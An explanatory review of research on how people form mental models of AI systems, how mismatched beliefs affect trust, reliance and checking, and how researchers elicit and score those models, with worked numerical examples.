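# Users' Mental Models of AI Systems and Their Effects on Trust and Safe Use

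## What a mental model of an AI system is

A mental model is a person's beliefs about what a system does, how it works and where it fails. People use these beliefs to predict what the system will do and to decide what to do with it. The beliefs may be wrong, and people often cannot put them fully into words. Psychologists and designers have studied people's mental models of calculators, thermostats and text editors since the 1980s, and more recently their models of AI.

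A student might ask a chatbot for five articles on sleep and memory and receive five titles with authors and years. If the student believes that the chatbot works like a search engine, they will conclude that every title exists, and that if the library has no record of one, the library is probably at fault. If they believe instead that the chatbot composed the list piece by piece from patterns in its training text, they will conclude that any of the titles could be a plausible invention and that all five need checking. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists confusing generating with searching among the distortions that studies of users have found.

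The search-engine belief is partly true. Many chatbots can run a web search, and the same product may search for one question and answer the next without searching. The student's model therefore predicts sometimes well and sometimes badly. When it predicts badly, there is a mismatch, meaning a difference between the user's beliefs and the system's actual behaviour. The word also covers a difference between the user's beliefs and the designers' understanding, and either kind of mismatch can occur without the other.

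### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, Craik thought that people run these models faster than real time and use the results to guide their decisions. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecast the tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

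Two influential books called *Mental Models* appeared in 1983. Philip Johnson-Laird wrote one, a general theory of how people understand and reason. Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited the other. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that its chapters concern specific examples such as heat, electricity and falling objects.

Johnson-Laird (1981) had set out the core of the theory two years earlier in *The Form and Function of Mental Models*, which reported an experiment in which 20 students drew conclusions from pairs of premises. The students reached the valid conclusion 92% of the time when a pair called for only one mental model, 46% when it called for two, and 28% when it called for three. Johnson-Laird attributed the drop to the load on working memory. He also suggested that understanding anything, such as inflation or a divorce, means having a "working model" of it in the mind. A clock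 is a working model of the solar system in this sense, and it does not have to be wholly accurate to be useful.

The research in Gentner and Stevens's collection looked at more lasting beliefs. *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) describes a study of how people think about electric circuits. People who pictured current as water flowing through a pipe made better predictions about combinations of batteries, while those who pictured it as a crowd moving through a hall with gates did better on resistors. This difference suggests that people were reasoning with these pictures, not just using them as figures of speech. Beliefs about a chatbot also last from one session to the next, so research on AI users mostly continues this line of work, though researchers still disagree about what counts as a mental model.

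In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the collection's opening chapter, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman describes watching people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on several types of calculator. Although all were reasonably experienced, they pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. One explained that "sometimes it doesn't register". In the middle of a problem, the same uncertainty made one person hesitate to press CLEAR for fear of erasing too much.

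Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, confuse similar devices and can run their models in their heads only to a limited extent. They also keep habits that they themselves call superstitions, such as pressing a calculator's clear key more times than necessary. Norman did not think this foolish, because one of the calculators did need two presses to clear everything, and always pressing extra times works on every machine and saves the user from remembering which is which. People adopt such habits where they know their model is incomplete. The evidence is observational and the devices are simple, but the point also applies to AI. A mental model includes some sense of how sure the user is of each part, and a user who is unsure may behave more safely than one who is confidently wrong.

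### What designers know and what users see

In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) distinguished three things that people tend to confuse. The design model is the designers' understanding of the system and of how people should use it. The user's model is the understanding that the user builds. The system image lies between the two and is everything about the system that the user can see, in which Norman included the controls, displays, manuals and error messages. For an AI product, it makes sense to add the name and the advertising.

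Users cannot see into the designers' minds, so they build a model only by interpreting the system image. Designers who want to be understood must therefore put their understanding into that image, and Norman warned them not to count on the manual, since people do not always read it. Norman's own refrigerator, for example, had two controls that interacted, but their labels, "freezer" and "fresh food", would naturally lead an owner to think that each set the temperature of one compartment. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had a single thermostat and that the other control divided the cold air between the compartments. A change took 24 hours to show its effect, so trial and error was little help in correcting the owner's model.

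Norman thought the designer's job was easiest for specialised tools such as the spreadsheet, which succeeded because it matched the way accountants already thought. He called the job "perhaps undoable" for a general-purpose system with almost unlimited uses. A chatbot is about as general-purpose as software gets, and its replies are themselves part of the system image. Its developers do not write what it says about its own abilities, so they cannot correct it as directly as a refrigerator's maker can correct a label. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), a research agenda on making language models understandable to users, observes that a chatbot can express uncertainty through hedged wording or a refusal, where older software might show a numerical score. Developers shape this behaviour through training and instructions, and the result is harder to control and interpret.

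### Knowing how to use it and knowing how it works

A functional model is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model is knowledge of how it works inside. A student who has learned to ask a language model for a link with each article title has a functional model. If the student can also explain why the language model produces titles of articles that don't exist, they have at least part of a structural model.

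Some researchers define mental models narrowly. Kieras and Bovair, in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, used the term only for "how-it-works knowledge" of a machine's internal workings. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* distinguishes mental models from memorised sequences of commands because a person can "run" a mental model, trying out an action in their head before taking it. A wider definition that includes beliefs about what a system can do is more helpful for AI, since most people who use a chatbot will never learn much about how it works internally but still hold such beliefs firmly.

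Teaching notes on UC Irvine's *Mental models* page give the usual view that functional models are enough for everyday use, while structural models help when something breaks and are hard to learn from use alone. Gentner reports that Kieras and Bovair's subjects operated a simulated device more accurately, and diagnosed its faults better, when they had a causal model of it and not just the procedure. The device was a simple control panel, and a person could learn all of its inner workings in a short lesson. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so the result does not settle how much structural knowledge an AI user needs.

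A user's mental model of an AI system can include knowledge of how it works and of when it fails, and a user can have one without the other. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, holds that a good mental model should help the user understand a system's "limits and boundary conditions". For AI, the most important of these is the error boundary, which separates the inputs a system handles correctly from those it gets wrong. One user may know from experience that a chatbot invents references on obscure topics but not know why, while another can explain the training process in detail but can't tell which titles in a list of references are invented.

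### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what the user needs in a situation where it could fail. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or letting it act. The two usually go together, but a student with a deadline in an hour may distrust a list the system produced and paste it in anyway.

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* notes that the technology industry has often embraced transparency as a way to build trust, while researchers who study users have come to argue for an appropriate level of trust, based on how much the system deserves. Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the system's reliability on the task at hand. Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong.

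An example shows why the words "on the task at hand" matter. Suppose a chatbot supplies 100 references, of which 80 are real and 20 are invented, and it ran a search for every real reference but for none of the invented ones. One student accepts 80 references at random and, on average, keeps 64 real and 16 invented ones while discarding 16 real ones. A second student knows that the searched references are real, looks for the sign that a search took place, and accepts exactly the 80 real ones. Both students accept 80% of the output of a system that is right 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated when judged by the totals, but only the second knows the error boundary and ends up with a usable reading list.

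What a person trusts also matters. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* distinguishes trust in the underlying model, in the application built on it, in the company that provides it, and in a particular function or type of output. Someone who rightly thinks a model is powerful may still be mistaken in thinking it can fill in a tax return unsupervised.

### Three comparisons

To say that someone "misunderstands" an AI system is to compare that person's model with something else, and studies differ in what they choose.

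Researchers may compare a user's mental model with the system itself. In a proposal for a workshop on mental models in human-AI interaction, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give the example of a programmer who uses a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files by itself. A .gitignore file lists the files that a programmer's version-control software should ignore. A programmer who wrongly believes that the agent cannot read those files may unknowingly send passwords or customer data to an outside company. This mismatch between the user's belief and the system's behaviour is the kind that matters for safety.

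Researchers may also compare the user's model with the designers' model. This can replace a comparison with the system itself only if the designers are right. Designers of a calculator nearly always are, but the abilities of language models are hard to predict even for experts. A user who has spent months on one narrow task may know better than the designers where the product fails. An interview study that scores users' answers against the designers' account would mark that user as mistaken.

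Two users who hold the same beliefs about a system have a shared mental model, which makes it easier for them to work together, but the beliefs can still be false. Gentner recounts how Willett Kempton interviewed people about their home heating and found two models of the thermostat. In one, which is correct for most household systems, the thermostat sets a target temperature and the furnace runs at a constant rate until the house reaches it. In the other, the thermostat is a valve that works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. A couple who share the valve model would agree on how to warm the house quickly, but they would be wrong. Kempton also looked at household thermostat records. Some families changed the setting twice a day, as the correct model would suggest. Others adjusted it constantly and sometimes turned it up very high, which follows from the valve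 model and wastes a lot of fuel. The records show only what people did, and families could have had other reasons for adjusting the thermostat so often, but the records fit the interviews well.

### What users' beliefs should be measured against

Judging whether a belief about a chatbot is accurate requires an account of what the chatbot is. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, offers one based on four distinctions.

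A deployed AI product includes more than a model trained to predict text. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers then adjust these weights using example answers and human ratings. Finally, a company builds the model into a product with standing instructions, filters and tools such as web search. The product's software can treat the model's text as a command, carry it out and feed the result back to the model. Whether the student's chatbot searches the web depends on how the product is set up, so nobody can tell just from knowing that the model learned by predicting words.

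For any input, a language model computes a learned probability for each possible next token, and a separate rule then selects one. The same request can therefore produce a different answer on a second try, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

"Memory" can mean three things: the model's weights, its context, or external stores. The weights hold a compressed, imperfect trace of the training data. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including the conversation so far, and its length is limited. External stores are logs, user profiles and documents that the product keeps outside the model and may insert into a later conversation.

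Task competence is not agency. A system can do a task well without having beliefs, wishes or intentions of the human sort.

The first three distinctions are matters of engineering, and one can check them for a given product if its maker publishes enough. The fourth is more open to dispute. Lin holds that current models lack human-like understanding and consciousness, but grants that the framework does not settle whether they "genuinely understand". The article provides a standard for judging beliefs but contains no data, so it does not test whether people who meet the standard use AI more safely.

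Lin uses the distinctions to diagnose six common misconceptions, each of which contains something true.

| The slogan | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "It is just autocomplete" | Models learn by predicting the next token | Further training and tools change what the product can do |
| "It is the average of the internet" | Training favours common patterns | Bland output often results from the product's settings |
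| "It just memorises its training data" | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "nothing" | The weights stay fixed during use, and products may store data | The three memories work differently |
| "Safety training is a removable filter" | Some products do have separate filters | Training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
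| "It thinks like a human", or "it understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without human-like minds | Skill does not prove agency, and lack of agency does not make the skill trivial |

The autocomplete slogan makes the product seem weaker than it is. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that gave an older language model access to genetic databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but GeneGPT shows that a model that predicts tokens can still look things up. Someone who thinks of an AI agent as autocomplete may connect it to an email account without much thought, assuming it can only produce text. But when software executes that text as commands, the agent can send emails.

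A statement about memory can be true of the model but dangerously misleading about the product built on it. "The model does not learn from your chats" is correct about the weights during ordinary use. But a therapist who concludes that nothing persists may paste in a patient's notes, which the product then keeps in its logs and the company may use to train a later model. The opposite belief is also risky, because a user who corrects a chatbot on Monday and assumes that it has learned may stop checking by Friday, although the product never stored the correction. Instead of asking whether the model remembers, Lin would ask where the product keeps information, how it reuses it and under what policy. To answer those questions, users need a clear privacy policy but very little knowledge of neural networks.

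## How users form mental models, and how a wrong one causes errors

People usually come to a chatbot with beliefs about what it is, drawn from other products, from dealing with people and from what they have read, and they revise these beliefs as they use it. Researchers have proposed several ways that users form a mental model of an AI system. Most users probably form theirs in more than one of these ways, but each leads to its own kind of mistake.

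### Analogy with familiar technology

Gentner and Gentner (1983) studied how people picture electric current and concluded, in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, that people use the structure of something familiar to reason about something new. If so, users of AI will carry over the limits and habits they learned from an older product, along with whatever the two products really have in common.

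Hoefer (2025), in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, saw users carry over expectations from older software to TellTime, a calendar that lets people describe their day aloud and uses a language model to turn the description into events. The system could generally handle long stories that jumped back and forth in time, but some of the 18 participants gave it clipped statements such as "9 am ate breakfast". One had learned to hurry from Siri, which prompts anyone who pauses. Another, used to Zoom's automatic transcripts, felt a need to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less experience of technology experimented more freely. In such a small convenience sample, that difference could be chance, but it is consistent with users carrying over expectations, since people who know more about older software have more to carry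 over.

These participants asked too little of the system. A student who thinks a chatbot is a search engine makes the opposite mistake and trusts titles that the chatbot made up. One can therefore predict the direction of a user's error only by knowing which older technology the user is comparing the system to.

### The system image

Norman wanted designers to put their understanding of a product into its system image. Hoefer points out that the makers of a product built on a language model can't fully do this, because they don't completely understand the product themselves.

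The interface is also misleadingly uniform. Users type questions the assistant nearly always gets right and questions it usually gets wrong into the same text box, and the answers come back in the same fluent prose. A user who goes by appearances will believe the assistant is about equally reliable at everything and will rely on it too much where it is weak. The interface can also stay the same when the company replaces the underlying language model, which Hoefer describes as new "brains" in the same old "skin". The user's mental model then goes out of date with nothing on the screen to show it.

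### Human-like cues

One TellTime participant thought of the AI as a "friendly, helpful little guy in the computer", and another greeted it before asking for a change. According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of sustained use, language models are especially likely to prompt such responses because they use ordinary language, keep up a conversation and appear to have intentions. Users then keep their mental models despite evidence that would otherwise make them reconsider how reliable the tool is.

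Users who think of an AI as a person may make two errors. They may forgive its mistakes as they would a colleague's, and so fail to learn from them. They may also expect its abilities to go together as a person's do, and assume that if it can explain a tax law, it can add up a column of figures. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that when people find that AI does not simply work or fail, as older machines did, they start to think of it as a coworker, and that this model does not fit either. Later experiments have varied the human-like cues to test their effects.

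### Explanations and hearsay

Many people have heard an explanation of language models before they use one. Lin traces how a phrase from such an explanation can become a folk theory, an informal account of how a technology works that circulates among people who use or discuss it. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of the size of language models, the origin of their training data and the harms of human-like text. The claim that models string words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) observes that people now apply the phrase even to models that differ substantially from those in the original paper.

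Hearsay therefore tends to produce beliefs that are too general and out of date. Lin finds the same problem in academic publishers' rules for authors. In April 2026 the Association for Psychological Science warned that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". This is true of plenty of output, but Lin objects that the warning encourages people to overlook what tools can add to a product, which is also the mistake behind the autocomplete slogan.

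*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) notes that folk theories also include ideas about the builders' motives, such as the belief that a platform's goals conflict with those of its users. Someone may be right about a company's motives and still be unable to predict what its product will do. Hearsay does seem to matter in practice, since in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) found that videos about language models changed what people believed about the models.

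### First successes and failures

Users also learn by trying a system. They can't try everything, so they have to guess from a few answers how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses with an online survey in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a certain question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of test.

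For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their view because they saw no connection between, say, a television sitcom and arithmetic. The researchers then trained a program on these judgements to predict when people would change their minds. On average, it estimated the probability of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so a wrong first answer seems to affect people's views more than a right one does.

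Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise about an AI by treating it as having a single overall ability and ranking tasks by how hard they are for humans. People then take success on a hard task as a sign of high ability, and failure on an easy one as a sign of low ability. This reasoning can go badly wrong for a machine, although it is sensible for a person and standardised tests rest on similar assumptions.

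To test the idea, researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Newer models would do much better. ChatGPT 3.5's successes had no relation to how hard people found the problems, but participants who had to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. This effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

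Believing that an AI has a single overall ability leads people to use it for everything or for nothing. In a further experiment, participants repeatedly assigned two types of problem to either a human or an AI. Humans got 78% of the first type and 23% of the second right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the second type. After 60 rounds with feedback, a third of the participants who had worked with a human-like version of the AI still gave it both types.

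The same reasoning can make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that answers questions about raising children. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were easier to understand. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, and advice on brands of baby food is a strange one. Afterwards, 39% of parents who saw strange mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so people were turning down a useful tool partly because of how its mistakes looked.

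### Why AI is harder to learn than ordinary software

Users most need to learn a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. A boundary is easy to learn if users can describe it in terms of things they can see, if the system behaves consistently on each side of it, and if it does not change. A pocket calculator that can display only eight digits has such a boundary. AI systems often meet none of these conditions.

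Language models' abilities are uneven in ways that do not match the categories people use. Saßmannshausen and Wagener write that users cannot see the line between what these models can and cannot do, and that tasks which look alike may fall on opposite sides of it. Their examples, such as writing a poem of exactly 25 words, come from older models, so a user who memorised that list of weaknesses would now have an outdated mental model.

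Outputs also vary, so a few tries can mislead users and leave them with opposite views of the same system. A spreadsheet formula that works once will work again on the same figures. But if an assistant gets 40% of a certain type of question right, and each result is independent of the others, a user who tries two such questions has a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of seeing two correct answers and concluding that the assistant is good at them. Another user has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing it fail both and concluding that it is bad at them.

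A user's mental model can become outdated when developers update the system. Hoefer cites research on people who discovered early on how little voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa could do, and who did not test their limits again after the assistants had improved. This kind of error is hard to correct because users who expect too little of an assistant stop asking, and so never see the evidence that would change their minds. Users who expect too much will eventually run into the assistant's failures, at least where failures are easy to spot. A review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues finds that trust in AI teammates tends to fall over time because people overestimate them at first.

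### What a wrong model costs

Only some false beliefs do harm. To see which, suppose a user has several types of task and can either rely on an assistant or work alone. For each type, let *n* be the number of tasks, *a* the assistant's accuracy and *h* the user's accuracy. The user does not know *a* and must act on a belief about it, *b*. A user who wants as many correct answers as possible will rely on the assistant when *b* is greater than *h* and work alone otherwise.

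If *a* and *b* are both above *h*, or both below it, the user makes the right choice, however inaccurate the belief may be. The user loses answers only when *h* lies between them, so that the belief puts user and assistant in the wrong order. The expected loss on that type of task is then

loss = *n* × |*a* − *h*|

and the total cost of a wrong model is the sum of these losses over all the types that the user has misjudged.

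Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of type A and 20 of type B. It gets 76 of the type A questions right, which is better than the user could do, but only 8 of type B, where the user alone would get 14. The developer then releases an update that gets 75 of type A and 17 of type B right.

| What the user does | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 76 + 8 = 84 | 75 + 17 = 92 |
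| Accepts type A, answers type B alone | 76 + 14 = 90 | 75 + 14 = 89 |

Before the update, knowing the error boundary gives a user six more correct answers (20 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 6). The update raises the assistant's own score from 84 to 92, but a user who still follows the old boundary drops from 90 to 89. A user who never learned any boundary and accepts everything now scores 92, three points higher. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people who understood the error boundary got better results, and the example shows why that understanding also needs to be current.

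Before the update, a user who thinks the assistant gets 65% of type B questions right overestimates it by 25 percentage points. This does no harm, because 65% is still below the user's own 70%, so they answer the questions themselves. If the same user thought the assistant got 75% right, they would rely on it and get six more questions wrong. A survey of how accurate people think an AI is will therefore be a poor guide to harm unless it also measures how well they would do without it. People can also misjudge their own accuracy. After the update, a user who knows that the assistant gets 17 of the 20 type B questions right, but thinks they would get 18 themselves, will keep working alone and get 14.

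The same arithmetic applies to the experiment with two types of mathematics problem. Giving the AI the problems that humans do better loses 12 correct answers in every hundred (0.78 − 0.66). Refusing to use it for the others loses 43 (0.66 − 0.23). Dreyfuss and Raux designed the tasks to make too much reliance likely, but in that setting too little reliance would have reduced accuracy more.

Vafa and colleagues use a similar rule, in which a person asks a language model a question when they are confident enough that it will answer correctly. They prove that a better model can then give worse results under some patterns of use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may use it for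 all their mathematics and get wrong answers, while a user of the first model would use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

The researchers also looked for this effect in eight real language models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when being 50% sure was enough for them to use a model, but worst when they needed to be 99% sure. This is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more, because the scores at the 99% threshold only ranged from 0.379 to 0.392 and the expectations came from a program the researchers had trained. All eight models are also now old.

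Besides the two options considered so far, users can also check an answer. Suppose that looking it up in a reliable source takes 3 minutes and that an undetected wrong answer wastes 30 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%, so a sensible user checks whenever they believe the assistant's accuracy is below 90%.

With the original assistant, a user who checks nothing misses 16 errors and loses 480 minutes, while one who checks everything spends 300 minutes. A user who knows the error boundary spends 60 minutes checking only the 20 type B questions and loses 120 minutes to the four errors in type A, for a total of 180. A user who knows only that the assistant is right 84% of the time will check everything, which takes two hours more than the user who knows the boundary needs.

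After the update, average accuracy is 92%, so the user who relies on the average stops checking and loses 240 minutes to eight errors. The user who knows the new boundary still checks type B, where accuracy is 85%, and loses 210 minutes. Knowing the boundary now saves only half an hour because the assistant's accuracy has become less uneven. If each error lost the user 300 minutes instead of 30, checking every answer would be worthwhile with either version, and knowing the boundary would save no time. Knowing such a boundary is most useful when errors are serious enough to matter but not so serious that the user would check every answer anyway.

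### When several people use the same system

Much work with AI involves more than one person. In 1993, the psychologists Converse, Salas and Cannon-Bowers proposed the main theory of how teams coordinate their understanding, for research on team training. They argued that teammates with similar mental models of their task and of each other perform better because they can predict what the others will need and do. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2023) review this research in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* and ask whether it can be extended to AI.

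In the original theory, each person has up to four mental models: of the task, the equipment, what their teammates are like, and how the team works together, including who does what and who passes information to whom. Later researchers often reduce these to a task model and a team model. An AI agent fits awkwardly into either scheme because it is equipment that also does a share of the team's work.

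Similar models seem to help teams. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, those whose members had more similar models of the task and the team performed better. But people can share a wrong model, like the couple with the thermostat. Andrews and colleagues suggest that agreement is enough when any consistent convention would work, such as which side to pass on in a corridor. When there is a right answer, as with how a plane handles, the models also have to be accurate. An AI system's error boundary also has a right answer, so users' models of it need to be accurate too.

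Teammates do not need to know all the same things. A statistician and a biologist can work together without learning each other's subject, provided each knows when to ask the other. Psychologists call this transactive memory. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) adds that colleagues may disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. In a team that uses AI, one person can therefore know the AI's error boundary for everyone, but the others must know who that person is and whether that person has looked at the work.

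With AI, too much similarity could even be a drawback. Holstein and Satzger argue that people who work with AI need mental models of the subject, of how the AI processes information, and of which of the two is better at what. They warn that if a person's thinking gradually comes to match the AI's, the person will rely on it too much and stop catching its errors. Their proposals were untested when published, but the warning is consistent with the worked example, where the user adds six correct answers only by getting type B questions right that the assistant gets wrong.

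Whether an AI can share a mental model with a person depends on the definition. In 2010 Jonker and colleagues proposed that two teammates share a model to the extent that they give the same answers to questions about the task and the team. By that test an AI can share a model with a person, whether or not it has a mind. Andrews and colleagues broadly accept this approach but find two difficulties with it. First, an AI built for a task has something like a model of the task, but usually none of the people using it. Second, if the AI's behaviour is fixed, a person can only learn what it does, not negotiate a common understanding with it, so the issue is again the accuracy of the person's model. At the time, they knew of no study that had measured the models of both the human and the AI members of a team.

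They wrote their review before ChatGPT and assumed that an AI could not easily fill in a questionnaire. A language model can now do so, but its answers may not match what it later does, so comparing them with a colleague's would not be enough to show that the two share a mental model. Lindley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, say an agent "understands" something only as shorthand for the information it keeps about the team's work and the actions it takes. They treat people's mental models, the agent's stored information, and whether the people's and agent's actions fit together as separate matters. This usage is safer because an agent can have access to a team's plan and still act on a part that the team dropped last week. They also cite Shaikh and colleagues, who found that language models do less than people to establish that both sides in a conversation understand each other, and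 seem to presume this understanding instead.

People who use the same AI system can disagree about it without noticing. Suppose one person knows that the assistant in the worked example is bad at type B questions. She passes on all 100 of its answers, expecting her colleague to redo the 20 of type B. He believes the assistant is reliable on every question, so he sends the list to a client unchanged. The client gets 84 correct answers, when the team could have produced 90. If both of them distrust type B but neither says so, they may each spend an hour checking the same 20 questions. After an update, one may notice that the assistant has improved while the other keeps redoing its work.

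Lindley and colleagues describe something close to this in two small teams, though the members disagreed mostly about the work, not the AI. In a machine-learning group, from which seven members took part, people believed they shared an objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success. They often didn't notice these differences until the next meeting. Members also reported that AI agents increased the amount of code and analysis the group produced, which widened the gap between what existed and what any one person understood. In a scientific team, an agent asked the members questions about a planned analysis one at a time, and three people gave three different answers to the same question.

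## How researchers find out what users believe

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they get people to say, draw, choose or do something and infer the beliefs behind it. This is called elicitation. Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods used for AI into four groups: interviews and open questions, participant-led accounts, structured tests, and things participants make, such as drawings. Each method depends on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare.

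### What the participant does

In an interview or an open-ended questionnaire, participants describe the system in their own words, and the researcher sorts their statements by theme. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, suggest asking people to describe the main steps of an algorithm and to say whether they can imagine situations in which it would give wrong answers. The second question is about the error boundary, which people may not bring up themselves. An interviewer can follow up a vague answer, but the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. People's accounts can also be too general. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), a study with 16 participants, most mental models were too abstract to help people explain individual searches.

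In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they use the system, as Norman's calculator users did. The researcher learns which beliefs come up during the work, but the long transcripts take a lot of time to analyse. In a variant, the researcher replays a recording afterwards and asks participants to explain what they were doing. In teach-back, participants explain the system as if teaching it to someone else. This gives a more connected account, and the gaps in it are easier to see.

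Structured tests are quicker to score. A comprehension test might use multiple-choice questions about how the system works. A prediction test presents a case and asks what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to ask for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and to have a clear rationale for the cases they choose. In another task, participants look for deliberate mistakes in an explanation. Some questionnaires only ask people how well they think they understand the system. Their answers may not reflect their actual understanding, because people often overestimate how well they understand complicated systems.

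The last group of methods includes drawing and card sorting. A drawing can show parts and connections that people would not think to mention, though the researcher usually has to ask what it means. In card sorting, participants arrange cards that name parts or actions of the system. Participants don't need to find their own words, and the researcher can test far more people than in interviews. But to write the cards, the researcher must already have a fair idea of what people believe.

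The following example shows how much the choice of method matters. The programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, one of which contains passwords, might respond to six tasks as follows.

| Task | What the programmer might say or do | What the researcher still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Interview: "What can the agent read?" | "Everything in my project" | Whether "everything" includes the ignored files |
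| Think-aloud while using the agent to fix a login error | "It can't see the passwords, so I'll leave them there" | Why the programmer believes this |
| Teach-back to a new colleague | "Git ignores those files, so the agent does too" | Whether the programmer had this reason in mind before having to explain |
| Prediction: "Will the agent open the password file?" | "No, I'm 90% sure" | Whether the programmer would act on this belief with real passwords |
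| Drawing of the agent and its surroundings | The agent sits inside the laptop, with no line to an outside company | Whether the programmer forgot the company or does not know that it receives data |
| Card sort | "Checks the ignore list" comes before "Reads files" | Whether the programmer would have thought of the list without the card |

An interviewer who stopped at the first answer would record a correct belief. Only the drawing task covers where the data goes. Sanchez and colleagues planned a similar exercise for their workshop. Researchers work in pairs, and one elicits the other's mental model of a coding agent or an image generator, using a method of their choice.

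### Scoring accuracy

Hoffman and colleagues score a user's explanation by comparing it with an expert's. They break each explanation down into concepts, the relations between them, and propositions, which are the separate claims it makes. In their example, an expert's short account of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations and six propositions (such as that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft). The researcher then counts how much the two explanations have in common.

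Researchers can turn this count into a percentage in two ways. Suppose an expert's account of a coding agent contains eight propositions, and a user makes five claims, four of which match it. Then 80% of the user's claims are right (4/5), but they cover only 50% of the expert's account (4/8). The first figure favours people who say little and the second favours people who say a lot, so a study should report both.

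Neither figure reflects how much a mistake matters. If the user's one false claim is that the agent cannot read ignored files, that belief could expose customers' data, while the four missing propositions may be about training methods and have no effect on what the user does. A researcher interested in safe use could give more weight to the propositions that affect decisions, or report them separately.

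The expert's account may also be wrong or out of date, especially for a product that changes every few weeks. A prediction test avoids this problem because the researcher can run the system and see what happens. A coding agent may open a file in one run and not in the next, so it is better to run it ten times and ask users to predict how many times it will open the file. If it does so seven times, a user who said eight has a better model than one who said two. The prediction still doesn't show why the user made it. Someone who thinks the agent always opens every file would do fairly well on this question and badly on others.

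### Scoring agreement

To find out whether two people share a mental model, researchers compare their answers with each other instead of with the system. Suppose two programmers each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the agent, and each gets seven right. They agree on all ten answers if they missed the same three questions, but on only four if they missed no questions in common, even though both are 70% accurate in either case.

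Some agreement is due to chance. If two people each say "yes" to eight of the ten questions, they will agree on 68% of them on average even if their answers are unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two people agree on eight questions, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, much lower than their raw agreement of 80%. A low kappa within a team is a reason to find out what each member believes. The accuracy scores then show whose beliefs the others should adopt.

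### A worked case: recommender systems

*Identifying Group-Specific Mental Models of Recommender Systems* (2021) shows how these choices work in a large sample. A recommender system is software that picks items for each user, such as films on Netflix or songs on Spotify. The paper builds on a smaller study, and both are part of Johannes Kunkel's dissertation, *Mental Models, Explanations, Visualizations*. In the smaller study, the researchers interviewed ten regular Netflix users, had them think aloud while looking for a film, and asked them to draw how the recommendations work. One participant pictured a monster handing out recommendations with its tentacles, but all ten described at least parts of the same process, in which Netflix collects data, builds a profile, compares it with other profiles or items, and presents the results.

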